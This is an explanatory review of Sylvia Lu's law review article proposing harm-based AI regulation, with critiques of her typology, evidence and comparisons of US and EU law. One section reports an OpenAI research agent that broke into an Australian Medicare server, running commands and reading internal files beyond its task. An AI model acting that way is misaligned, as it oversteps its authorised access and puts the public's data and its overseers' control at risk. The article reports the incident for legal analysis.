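# Sylvia Lu's "Regulating Algorithmic Harms": the case for building AI law around harm

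## The article and its idea of an algorithmic harm

*Regulating AI Harms* is a law review article by Sylvia Lu, an assistant professor at American University Washington College of Law. It appeared in the *Florida Law Review* on 1 January 2026, after circulating for more than a year as a working paper called "Regulating Algorithmic Harms". Lu argues that lawmakers should build AI law around the harms that AI systems do to people's civil rights, including harms too small or too well hidden for anyone to complain about. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known rival model, instead sorts AI systems in advance by how dangerous they are likely to be.

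Lu teaches privacy law, AI law and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), according to American University's *Sylvia Lu*. She studied law and business in Taiwan, worked in the copyright office there, and earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 2023 with a dissertation comparing approaches to AI regulation. She then spent two years at the University of Michigan Law School. Two of her earlier articles dealt with algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system works or how a company governs it. Opacity is also a major topic in the new article.

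Lu's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a talk under an earlier title at a Berkeley seminar in November 2023 and a presentation at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference on 30 May 2024. The fullest statement of the argument is Lu's working paper *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, which is dated 3 September 2024 and runs to more than sixty pages. In November 2024 she wrote an essay for general readers in The Conversation, where she used a shorter name for her subject, "intangible, cumulative harm". Gizmodo republished the essay as *How the Law Can Tame Artificial Intelligence*.

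A later abstract of *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* replaces "algorithmic harms" with "AI harms", and it places the duty to assess them on "AI actors" instead of the September abstract's "AI developers". The second change could matter in practice, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system is an actor but not a developer. The argument has the same structure in both abstracts.

### Harm, risk and when the law steps in

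A harm is damage that someone has suffered. A risk is the chance of future damage, and people usually measure it by how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. A car with faulty brakes poses a risk as soon as it leaves the factory, but it causes harm only if it hits someone.

The law can act before an injury (*ex ante*), for example by requiring brake tests before sale, or afterwards (*ex post*), through liability. Under liability, the injured person sues, proves that the defendant caused the damage and collects compensation. Nobody has to predict the harm in advance, but the victim has to know about the injury and trace it to somebody, which AI makes difficult. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at Colorado, points out in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms tend to be systemic, that causation is hard to prove, and that some of the damage may not have happened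 yet. She thinks this partly explains the appeal of risk regulation, though she warns that it brings known problems from other fields.

One common regulatory tool is the impact assessment, in which an organisation writes down what a system does, whom it could hurt and how, and what the organisation has done about it. The organisation usually does this before release, and a regulator may get to read the result.

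Lu wants AI law to move from risk regulation to what she calls harm regulation. Much of what she proposes (impact assessments, individual rights and duties of disclosure) would apply before an injury or while one is building up, rather than through lawsuits afterwards. Under a risk-based law, a company determines which tier its product falls into and may owe nothing further if the tier is low. Lu would have the company identify which of a list of named harms its product does, including slight ones. The two approaches are less opposed than their names suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, for instance, keeps risk assessment as the method but makes the prevention of harms, meaning "realized negative impacts", its goal.

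### The definition and its three features

In the working paper, Lu defines a harm as something that leaves an interest of a person or group "worse than it would have been if the harms had not taken place". Algorithmic harms are the problems arising from AI applications that diminish civil rights and democratic values, and she sorts them by the interest they damage: privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. She uses "AI" broadly to include most machine learning and big-data systems as well as chatbots.

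Lu's definition excludes copyright infringement, unfair competition and job losses because they affect people in particular roles, and she focuses on interests that every citizen shares. It also excludes environmental damage and the "highly speculative" harms of artificial general intelligence.

Lu argues that three features make algorithmic harms harder to deal with than traditional ones. She calls the first ubiquity. She cites figures showing that more than seventy percent of Americans deal with AI in daily life, some because they chose a virtual assistant and others because a lender ran their credit file through a model. She also cites a forecast that 700 million people will use AI tools by the end of the decade, but more than a billion already use AI. Opting out is hard when the cameras are in shops, schools and airports. This evidence shows that AI is everywhere, but doesn't quite show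 that the harm is too. To connect the two, Lu says that reported incidents are a small fraction of the total, which may well be right but can't be established from the reported incidents.

The second feature is that many of these harms are intangible, involving no injury and no immediate loss of money. A shopper feels nothing when a camera scans her face, and may learn that the scan mattered only when someone steals her identity. Courts have been reluctant to recognise such harms, and companies find them easy to ignore. But Lu uses the term both for harms that affect dignity or liberty rather than the body or finances, and for harms that go unnoticed. A chatbot's racist insult is intangible in the first sense, although its target notices it at once. The distinction matters for the remedy, because disclosure helps people who do not know they have been harmed but does little for those who know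 and cannot get a court to recognise the harm.

The third feature, aggregation, carries most of the argument. A harm may be negligible in one instance and serious in sum. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a social media feed tuned to hold attention adds ten minutes a day to the time each user spends on it. Nobody would sue over ten minutes. Over a year they come to about 61 hours per user, and across a million users to about 61 million hours. (Whether those hours are a harm is a further question. Some users will have enjoyed them. The arithmetic shows only how a quantity that no one would notice in a day becomes large enough for a regulator to care about.)

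Lost minutes add up, but in Lu's other cases the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones. One tracking app reveals little about a person, but a data broker that joins the records of many apps and websites can build a detailed picture of that person's life, including things that no single record shows. Even a careful review of each app on its own would miss this harm entirely.

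Aggregation also makes causes hard to trace. Lu describes a job applicant whose social media posts allow an AI system to infer something about her mental health. A hiring algorithm uses the inference, and the applicant gets no interview and has no way of connecting the refusal to her posts. Anyone who wants to test Lu's claims faces the same difficulty, and Lu is not consistent about it. When discussing aggregation, she reports a correlation between social media algorithms and psychiatric disorders in teenagers, and grants that the causal link has been hard to establish. In her introduction, and again in the essay for general readers, she treats the link as a fact, though the cautious version is better supported.

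### Individuals, groups and society

Lu divides the victims of algorithmic harms into three classes, which match the individual, collective and societal levels described by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whose work she cites. The first class is individuals, including people who never chose to use an AI product. For example, a university may rank applicants with an algorithm, or a company may scrape photographs from the web that show people who have never heard of it.

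Harm to groups can reach people whose data nobody collected directly, sometimes through a personal connection. Someone who uploads contacts and family photographs also gives the platform information about friends and relatives, and Lu quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's example of genetic data, in which one person's sample reveals part of the family's genome. In other cases the members of the group have never met. A clustering algorithm finds that people who behave in a certain way tend to have a certain trait, such as a pregnancy or an illness, and then assigns the trait to anyone who behaves the same way. Lu cites a data broker that sorted Facebook users under headings such as "AIDS patients". A person who has guarded her own data carefully can still end up on such a list because the system learned what to look for from other people's data, so individual consent does not prevent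 this harm. Lu also includes groups of people who share a race, gender or income level and whom a biased system treats worse.

Lu holds that society suffers the sum of these harms, but her best example is a loss that falls on everyone, including people no system ever tracked. Under the Fourth Amendment, American police generally need a warrant to search where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. If constant tracking leads people to expect less privacy, the law may come to protect less of it. But a harm that nobody notices cannot lower anybody's expectations. Lu concedes that the worry applies mainly to people who are aware of the tracking, and answers that corporate data scandals have been making the public aware.

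### What Lu takes from earlier work

Much of this comes from privacy law. In *Privacy Harms*, published in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2022, Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove classify the ways misuse of personal data hurts people. They were challenging the requirement that plaintiffs prove harm. According to Solove's summary of the article, this requirement applies in most tort and contract cases, federal courts impose it before they will hear any case, and it has badly weakened the enforcement of privacy law. Lu borrows their account of harm as a setback to well-being, their point that small harms grow when many actors repeat them, and their criticism of the courts. She goes beyond privacy because, she argues, a single AI system often damages several interests at once.

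Citron and Solove argue that in many cases the law should not require harm, because harm is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit. Lu, by contrast, puts harm at the centre. The two positions are compatible as long as companies must look for harm and victims don't have to prove it, which is how Lu designs her duties. But a legislature that wrote "harm" into a statute carelessly could bring back the requirement that Citron and Solove wanted to remove.

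Lu also inherits a limitation of the standard privacy taxonomies. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) notes that these taxonomies grew out of American case and tort law, while empirical research finds that people experience privacy harms very differently from how the taxonomies describe them. A typology designed for lawmakers may therefore miss things that matter to the people it is meant to protect.

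Two earlier taxonomies deal with algorithms directly. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency), published *Algorithms and Economic Justice* with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal in 2021. They separated harms caused by flawed design, such as discriminatory results, from systemic problems caused by sophisticated algorithms, including surveillance and unfair competition. Renee Shelby and colleagues wrote *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) for computer scientists, and Lu objects that work of this kind does not sort harms by legal norms. She sorts them by the interest harmed, so a lawyer can use her categories without first working out what went wrong in the code, and a new technique does not require a new category. However, her categories give an engineer less idea of what to fix.

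### When the system is less biased than the people it replaces

Lu's definition of harm relies on a comparison, and it is weakest in specifying the baseline. In another invented case, a bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 20 in every 100 creditworthy applicants from a minority and 10 in every 100 from the majority. The bank replaces them with software that wrongly refuses 14 and 10. The software is plainly biased, but the minority as a group is better off. If "what would otherwise have happened" means the loan officers' decisions, it is hard to see how the software has harmed that group.

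The 14 need not all come from among the 20, and an applicant whom the officers would have approved but the software turns down is worse off. Lu's definition covers her case but not the bias against the group, which is what most people would want an equality rule to cover.

Her wording does suggest a way out, because she compares the outcome with a world in which the *harm* had not taken place, not one in which the bank never bought the software. On that reading the right comparison is with unbiased software, and the four extra refusals count. But then one must already know that unequal treatment is a harm before applying the test, so the comparison doesn't help to identify the harm. The standard comes from the other half of the definition, the civil right to equal treatment. Smuha's version is clearer on this point. As LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) reports it, harm is a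 "wrongful setback" to an interest, so the definition openly includes a judgment about wrongs. Lu cites Smuha but doesn't adopt the word "wrongful".

Lu does not compare AI systems with the human decisions they replace in her definition, her typology or her three proposals. This omission is surprising because, as Kaminski recalls, early debate about AI law centred on what should happen when a machine takes over from a human driver, doctor or judge. Lu notes in a footnote that some AI applications aim to promote equity, but she sets them aside to concentrate on those that produce unequal outcomes.

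Lu comes closest to asking for a comparison with existing practice in her list of what an impact assessment should contain, which tells companies to look for less harmful alternatives. Her examples are a different target variable (the quantity that the system predicts), a changed business model and less intrusive use of data. These all change the system or the business around it, and none of them is keeping the loan officers. A bank that followed the list would find its four extra refusals and come under pressure to reduce them, which is good. But it would have nowhere to record the six refusals that the software had prevented, and a regulator who saw only the first number might make the bank go back to using loan officers. Adding existing practice to the list of alternatives would mostly fix this.

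## Four kinds of harm and two conditions that make them worse

In the working paper, Lu names four primary kinds of algorithmic harm: eroding privacy, undermining autonomy, diminishing equality and impairing safety. Two conditions, which she calls accountability paucity and algorithmic opacity, make these harms harder to notice and stop. Lu keeps all six headings in a later abstract.

### Privacy and autonomy

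Harm to privacy begins with data collection. Machine learning systems need a lot of data, so companies take it from apps, phones, public records and websites. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and computed the geometry of the faces in them to identify people. Lu regards biometric data as especially sensitive because people can't replace leaked fingerprints the way they can change a leaked password.

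A system can infer personal data that nobody gave it. Lu's examples include software that predicts skin cancer from photographs. She counts such inferences as privacy harms in themselves. This is the more distinctive part of her account, because a rule about collecting data does not obviously apply to a fact that a company inferred. Constant collection and inference amount to surveillance, which people can't see the way they can see a camera.

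Undermining autonomy means using AI to interfere with people's choices. One method is deception, such as a fake video that persuades viewers that a politician said something outrageous. Another is personalisation, for which Lu relies on the legal scholar Karen Yeung's idea of the "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level. A hypernudge uses one person's data to tailor the nudge to her, and keeps adjusting it. The system records what she does, predicts which offer or layout will get her to act, shows it to her, and updates the prediction based on her response.

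The evidence for this category is the weakest of the four. Lu objects that tailoring serves the business and not the user, but the same is true of most advertising. Her definition of autonomy depends on freedom from "undue" intervention, and she doesn't say how much is undue. One of her examples is YouTube repeating advertisements until viewers pay for a subscription, which is irritating, but the viewers know what is happening. She also writes that tailored content significantly influences swing voters and therefore elections. For the 2016 American election, she cites an article about news in South Korea. Her evidence concerns the targeting of voters, which is much easier to show than a change in how they voted.

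### Equality and safety

AI can diminish equality by working better for some people than for others. Lu imagines a facial recognition system that correctly identifies 85 percent of its users but fails on every Black user. This could happen if 15 percent of the users were Black, and a company that looked only at the average would see nothing alarming. The same problem arises when a hospital with few resources adopts a system trained on a wealthy hospital's data.

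AI can also spread prejudice. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users and was producing racist messages within a day. Lu writes that ChatGPT likewise turned sexist and racist after talking to about 100 million people, but its underlying model stayed fixed during those conversations, and its stereotypes came mostly from its training. The harm may be just as real, but blocking abusive users, which would have helped with Tay, would have done little to prevent it.

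Lu's remaining equality harm is unfair decisions. Companies have used hiring algorithms that tend to filter out women because the training data reflected unfavourably on them, and lenders have used models that disadvantage poor or minority applicants.

Safety covers physical health, mental health and security. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Chatbots without safeguards have given users guidance on hurting other people and on suicide. Social media companies design feeds to keep people scrolling, which harms their health. Criminals can use machine learning to find weak points in a network, or "poison" a system by adding false information to its training data.

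The last category, safety, groups dissimilar harms. According to Lu, they share a threat that is often invisible. But a fatal crash is visible and immediate, and the victim's family knows whom to sue. Lu's case for a new kind of law rests on harms that are intangible and cumulative, and a crash is neither. Of the safety harms, addictive feeds fit her theory best.

### One system, four harms

Lu stresses that the categories overlap. Her example is software that detects cancerous cells early and estimates a patient's chances of survival. Suppose the software's owner erodes patients' privacy by passing the predictions to other companies. Those companies use the predictions, which may be wrong, to decide how to deal with patients, and some suffer discrimination. Others receive targeted offers of health supplements and unproven preventive treatments, which undermines their autonomy. Those who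 act on the offers may waste money and make bad medical decisions, which harms their safety. Patients may not detect any of these harms.

In this hypothetical example, none of the other harms follows by this route if the predictions never leave the hospital, so a regulator could prevent four kinds of harm with one rule about sharing data. The example also complicates the question of responsibility, because other companies use the cancer software's output to discriminate and to sell supplements, and the developer who has to assess the system may never learn what they did. The later abstract's wider term, "AI actors", could help if it brings those companies within the duty.

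### The biased health-care algorithm

One of Lu's main examples of unfair decision-making is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. She correctly reports that it placed Black patients in a lower risk group than their health warranted. She also says that unrepresentative data partly caused the bias, but the study she cites found a different cause.

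Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined the scores an algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider the programme for anyone above the 55th. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

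The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

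Including more Black patients in the data would not have solved this, because the algorithm would only have learned more precisely that they cost less. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The composition of the data cannot explain that difference, because it was the same in both cases. Later researchers have kept to this diagnosis. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the algorithm as a well-known case of label bias, where the "label" is the quantity that an algorithm learns to predict.

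Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but this figure also needs careful reading. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They could do this because they already had that year's health records. An algorithm has to make its prediction without those records, and the one the researchers retrained to predict illness fell far short of 46.5 percent. Doctors did not make up the difference either, since 19.2 percent of the patients who entered the programme were Black.

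Lu's abstract overstates the harm when it says that the algorithm "denied medical treatment" to Black patients, since the score governed access only to extra help. Her mistake about the cause weakens her proposals less than one might expect, because the alternatives she lists for companies to consider already include a different target variable, which is what this algorithm needed. But a company that believed her explanation would probably start by collecting more records of Black patients, which would leave the bias much the same.

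### Social media and teenagers

Addictive feeds are Lu's main example of a safety harm that grows unnoticed. She argues that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll each do little harm, so nobody paid attention to their combined harm until there was a mental health crisis among teenagers. Her evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

Her sources show that people were seriously worried, but they are weak evidence that social media was the cause. Lu cites an opinion column by Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, who called the crisis an emergency and wanted warning labels on social media platforms. She reports a 2018 British study that linked social media to poor sleep, depression and headaches, but she cites a hospital's web page about the study. The claim that Facebook and Instagram increased suicide and self-harm comes from lawsuits. She cites news reports of suits against Meta,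 which owns both platforms, in eight states in 2022 and a suit by dozens of state governments in October 2023. The plaintiffs still had to prove the accusations described in those reports.

Even a reliable correlation would leave open whether phone use causes teenagers' unhappiness or results from it, and whether any harm comes from the algorithm or from other parts of the platform. A teenager may sleep badly because her friends message her at midnight, or feel worse because classmates bully her in a group chat, and a chronological feed would change neither. A trial could separate these effects by giving some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then tracking their sleep and mood for several months. Lu needs such evidence more than most critics of social media do, because the duties she proposes apply to the AI system.

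A court case can't settle all this, because a jury has to decide whether a company's conduct harmed a particular plaintiff. The jury could find harm even if the average effect on teenagers were small. Such a verdict would fit Lu's wider argument less well than it might seem to, since her claim is about slight harm to very many people.

### Accountability and opacity

The first of Lu's aggravating factors, accountability paucity, has causes inside and outside the company. Inside the company, the people who gather the data, train the model and design the business may work in different departments or countries, and often no manager oversees the harms from start to finish. Most firms have no system for dealing with these harms because building one costs money and nobody has required it. Outside the company, victims lack the legal tools to find the harm and hold anyone liable for it. A privacy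 policy may list the data a company collects, but it seldom explains how the company measures or manages the harm its AI causes.

Lu traces algorithmic opacity to technical complexity, trade secrecy and undisclosed company practices. In discussing complexity, she emphasises that machine learning systems keep changing as they learn. Some do, but many models stay fixed between updates and are still no easier to understand.

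Her account of trade secrecy is more convincing. A court can't tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and disclosure could destroy the secrecy the law is supposed to protect. This encourages companies to claim protection for things that may not deserve it. Even if outsiders understood the software perfectly, they still wouldn't know which harms the company had already found or what it had done about them.

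The health-care study supports Lu on this point. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, so independent researchers often can only guess from outside at how a disparity arises. They could find the cause of this one because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the objective its makers had set. But access alone would not have been enough, because someone who checked only the cost predictions would have found little sign of bias.

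Lu reserves the word "harm" for "substantive injuries to legal interests" and treats aggravating factors such as opacity as procedural, so she doesn't count opacity as a fifth harm. A chess program can be opaque without injuring anyone, and a biased lending model would still refuse the wrong people if the bank published its code, though someone might then notice and complain. The distinction also shapes her remedies, which target the aggravating factors to reduce the primary harms. She hopes this will avoid restricting the technology more than necessary.

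A good objection is that the lack of an explanation can itself be part of the injury. Suppose a benefits office cuts off a claimant's payments, refuses to say why and gives her no way to appeal. Most people would think the office had wronged her even if the decision was correct. Lu could perhaps count this as a harm to autonomy, but her typology as it stands has no obvious place for an unfair procedure that reaches the right result.

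### What the typology leaves out

Lu leaves out copyright infringement, unfair competition and job displacement because she considers them "role-specific". Taken literally, that reason would exclude too much, since bias in hiring affects people only as job applicants and a misdiagnosis affects them only as patients. In a footnote, Lu herself describes job seekers, patients and students as "role-specific individuals" whom AI harms.

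The argument would be stronger if it were based on who holds the interest at stake rather than who is harmed, but Lu's exclusions would still be hard to explain. Everyone has a right to equal treatment, including people who aren't applying for a job, whereas copyright belongs to authors. But anyone who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright in it, so Clearview's billions of pictures raise a copyright question for a great many ordinary people. Nearly everyone of working age also has an interest in earning a living. The exclusion of environmental damage is even harder to explain this way, because such damage can affect everybody. Lu says only that it needs legal treatment elsewhere.

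Lu seems to choose which harms to include based on her list of civil rights and democratic values. That is a legitimate way to limit an article, and she says the typology is not exhaustive, but it is a less suitable basis for a general theory of AI law. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legal practitioners and policymakers, gives economic harms their own category, alongside disinformation, biased decisions and surveillance. A legislature that adopted Lu's list unchanged would require a company to examine whether its hiring software was unfair to women, but not whether its other software would soon replace half its employees.

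Lu excludes artificial general intelligence, a theoretical type of AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. This exclusion depends on how capable a system is, but many of the fears about such systems concern what they might do, such as pursuing a goal by means that nobody authorised. Less capable systems can do that too.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way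 to run its own commands on the Medicare server, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

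The breach fits best under safety, where Lu includes security. Her examples there involve criminals who use or attack AI, whereas no person had told this agent to break in. But she also mentions systems that choose harmful means of reaching the goals set for them, so her description of the causes fits this case better than her examples do.

Lu's aggravating factors fit this incident very well. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

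The primary harm is much harder to identify. If OpenAI is right, no patient lost any privacy. The flaw in the website existed before the agent found it, and the agency began strengthening its security after the warning. Under Lu's test, which compares people's interests with what they would have been otherwise, Australians might even be slightly better off. Few of them would accept that as a reason to ignore the breach. It matters mainly because of the risk that the next agent to do something similar will reach the patient records.

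A review commissioned by the Australian government recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such a rule would require a company to report what its system had done even if it could not identify anyone the system had hurt. Lu's four categories could still help the company judge how serious an incident was, but they would be a poor test of whether to report it.

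## Why Lu finds American, European and Japanese law inadequate

Lu's working paper compares three ways of governing AI. The United States mostly applies older laws, the European Union has written a statute for AI, and Japan relied on voluntary guidelines when she was writing. Lu finds something to admire in each, but she objects that all three miss harms that people can't see or that look slight one at a time. The law has changed in all three places since September 2024, and part of her criticism of the EU rests on commentary about a draft that lawmakers had already changed.

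### The United States

Lu calls the American approach "legal consumerism" because it protects people mainly as consumers. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so federal agencies apply existing laws to AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it advertises a product as free of bias and the product discriminates. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Other statutes ban discrimination in particular sectors, such as lending and housing. Lu considers this adaptability a strength because regulators can act against a new technology without waiting for a new law.

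In Lu's account, privacy statutes mostly don't cover what companies infer from people's data, and no federal law lets consumers challenge such an inference. The FTC can't investigate practices it doesn't know about, and may pursue only the few scandals that reach the public. Laws that protect individual consumers also do little for groups, or for people who never bought anything.

The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) supports her argument. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders an alert that warned them when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. Of the 8,185 people in the class action, 1,853 had been the subject of misleading reports that TransUnion sent to potential lenders. The Court held, by five votes to four, that those 1,853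 had standing to sue in federal court over TransUnion's carelessness about accuracy. The other 6,332 did not, because the Court found that a false label had not hurt them if no lender ever saw it. A false label that sits in a database until someone uses it is close to what Lu means by an intangible harm.

*TransUnion* limits private plaintiffs, but the FTC can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. In December 2023 it settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of friends or relatives, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid hadn't told shoppers about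 the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it. The settlement barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and made it delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

Lu suggests that the unfairness rule could cover this kind of software, and the Rite Aid order shows that it can. But the company settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory, and the system had run for about eight years. The complaint mostly described injuries that people noticed, such as being followed or searched. It is still unclear whether the FTC would have had a case on behalf of shoppers whom the cameras scanned but never flagged.

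The FTC can address cumulative harm more easily than Lu's criticism implies. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. This matches Lu's idea of aggregation, and she acknowledges it in a footnote. The statement is much less helpful on intangible harm, because emotional and other subjective effects ordinarily don't count. A feed that cost a million people a few dollars each would therefore be an easier case than one that made them all slightly unhappy. Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it now considered the order an undue burden on innovation.

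Lu misdescribes disparate impact. She writes that a lender is liable for it if its AI gives people lower scores because of a characteristic such as age or skin colour, but that is disparate treatment. Disparate impact concerns a rule that looks neutral, such as scoring applicants by ZIP code, but falls more heavily on one group without a good enough business reason. The difference matters because Lu later argues that AI can escape these laws by using proxies, and disparate impact is the doctrine best suited to catching proxies. Her conclusion has nonetheless become more accurate since she wrote, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

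### The European Union's AI Act

Lu calls the European approach "legal fundamentalism" because it starts from fundamental rights. The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems used in eight areas listed in Annex III, such as software that sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfake generators need little more than a disclosure. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other AI.

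Lu approves of the duties on high-risk systems because they make companies look for harm in advance and keep records. But she objects to how systems are sorted into risk levels. A system's level depends on how dangerous it looks on its own, so one that does slight harm many times ends up in one of the lower levels.

Manipulation is her clearest example. The Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Lu argues that a company can therefore wear down people's autonomy with many small pushes, none of which causes significant harm alone. She cites a 2021 article by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, which criticised the Commission's first draft. Recital 29 of the final Act, however, expressly includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The ban also doesn't require the company to have intended the harm.

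Recitals form the preamble to an EU law and guide its interpretation without creating duties. This recital has already shaped how the Commission reads the ban. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat cumulative effects as important in judging how severe a harm is. One example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead some towards suicide. But the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

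That requirement treats harm that builds up for one person differently from harm spread across many people. Suppose an app manipulates one user into gambling a little every day until she has lost her savings. Each push does little, but the total loss is significant for her, so the ban can apply. Now suppose a shopping app manipulates ten million people into wasting one euro each. Together they lose ten million euros, but nobody suffers a significant loss. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the number of victims is relevant, but it doesn't seem to be enough without a significant effect on individuals. Of these two cases, Lu's criticism holds only for the shopping app. Even that app might break EU consumer law, which bans unfair commercial practices whether or not they use AI.

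Lu is right that the Act imposes few requirements on everyday systems such as recommendation feeds, smart home devices and most chatbots. But her facial recognition example is misplaced. She criticizes the Act for treating private companies' use of the technology as less harmful than police use. The ban on live identification in public places does apply only to law enforcement, but a shop's system for identifying passers-by is still high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also forbids most uses of biometric data to identify people.

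The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. Slightly fewer systems now count as high-risk, because AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance is no longer a "safety component". The omnibus added no new high-risk use to Annex III, as Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

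It did add a ban that resembles what Lu recommends. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose, if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Nobody has to prove significant harm in the individual case, because legislators decided in advance that producing the image is harmful. But they did so only after "nudification" apps had spread, which is the kind of delay that worries Lu.

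### What other European laws add

The AI Act's low risk levels matter less for the largest social media companies because of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks from their recommendation algorithms. They must consider discrimination, elections, the protection of children and users' physical and mental well-being, then reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance. Under the EU's omnibus, these assessments are also the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms.

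Lu concedes that the AI Act isn't the only European law on AI, but she argues that other laws may not fill its gaps because enforcing them largely depends on someone noticing the harm. That argument doesn't work for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to look for the harm themselves. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view, which TikTok can still contest, that the app's addictive design broke the DSA. The Commission named infinite scroll and autoplay, two of the features Lu criticises. The DSA wouldn't require a smaller app with the same features to assess its risks in this way.

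Her objection that the Act examines systems one at a time is stronger. Lu is concerned with harm that appears only when systems combine, such as when biased data from one system feeds into decisions elsewhere. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems must, where relevant, study how their products interact with other AI systems after release. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess risks that could spread through the many products built on them. But neither duty makes anyone responsible for the combined effect of a tracking app, a data broker and an advertiser, and a DSA assessment covers only one company's service.

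Lu also argues that the Act gives victims too few ways to challenge harmful AI. Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, even if the breach didn't hurt them. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee an investigation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision about them, but only if the decision is based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects. It therefore doesn't help a person harmed by a social media feed.

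The two rights are supposed to work together. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that a right to complain is ineffective without information to act on. A person can't report biased training data if all she knows is that the bank refused her. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't suspect anything went wrong.

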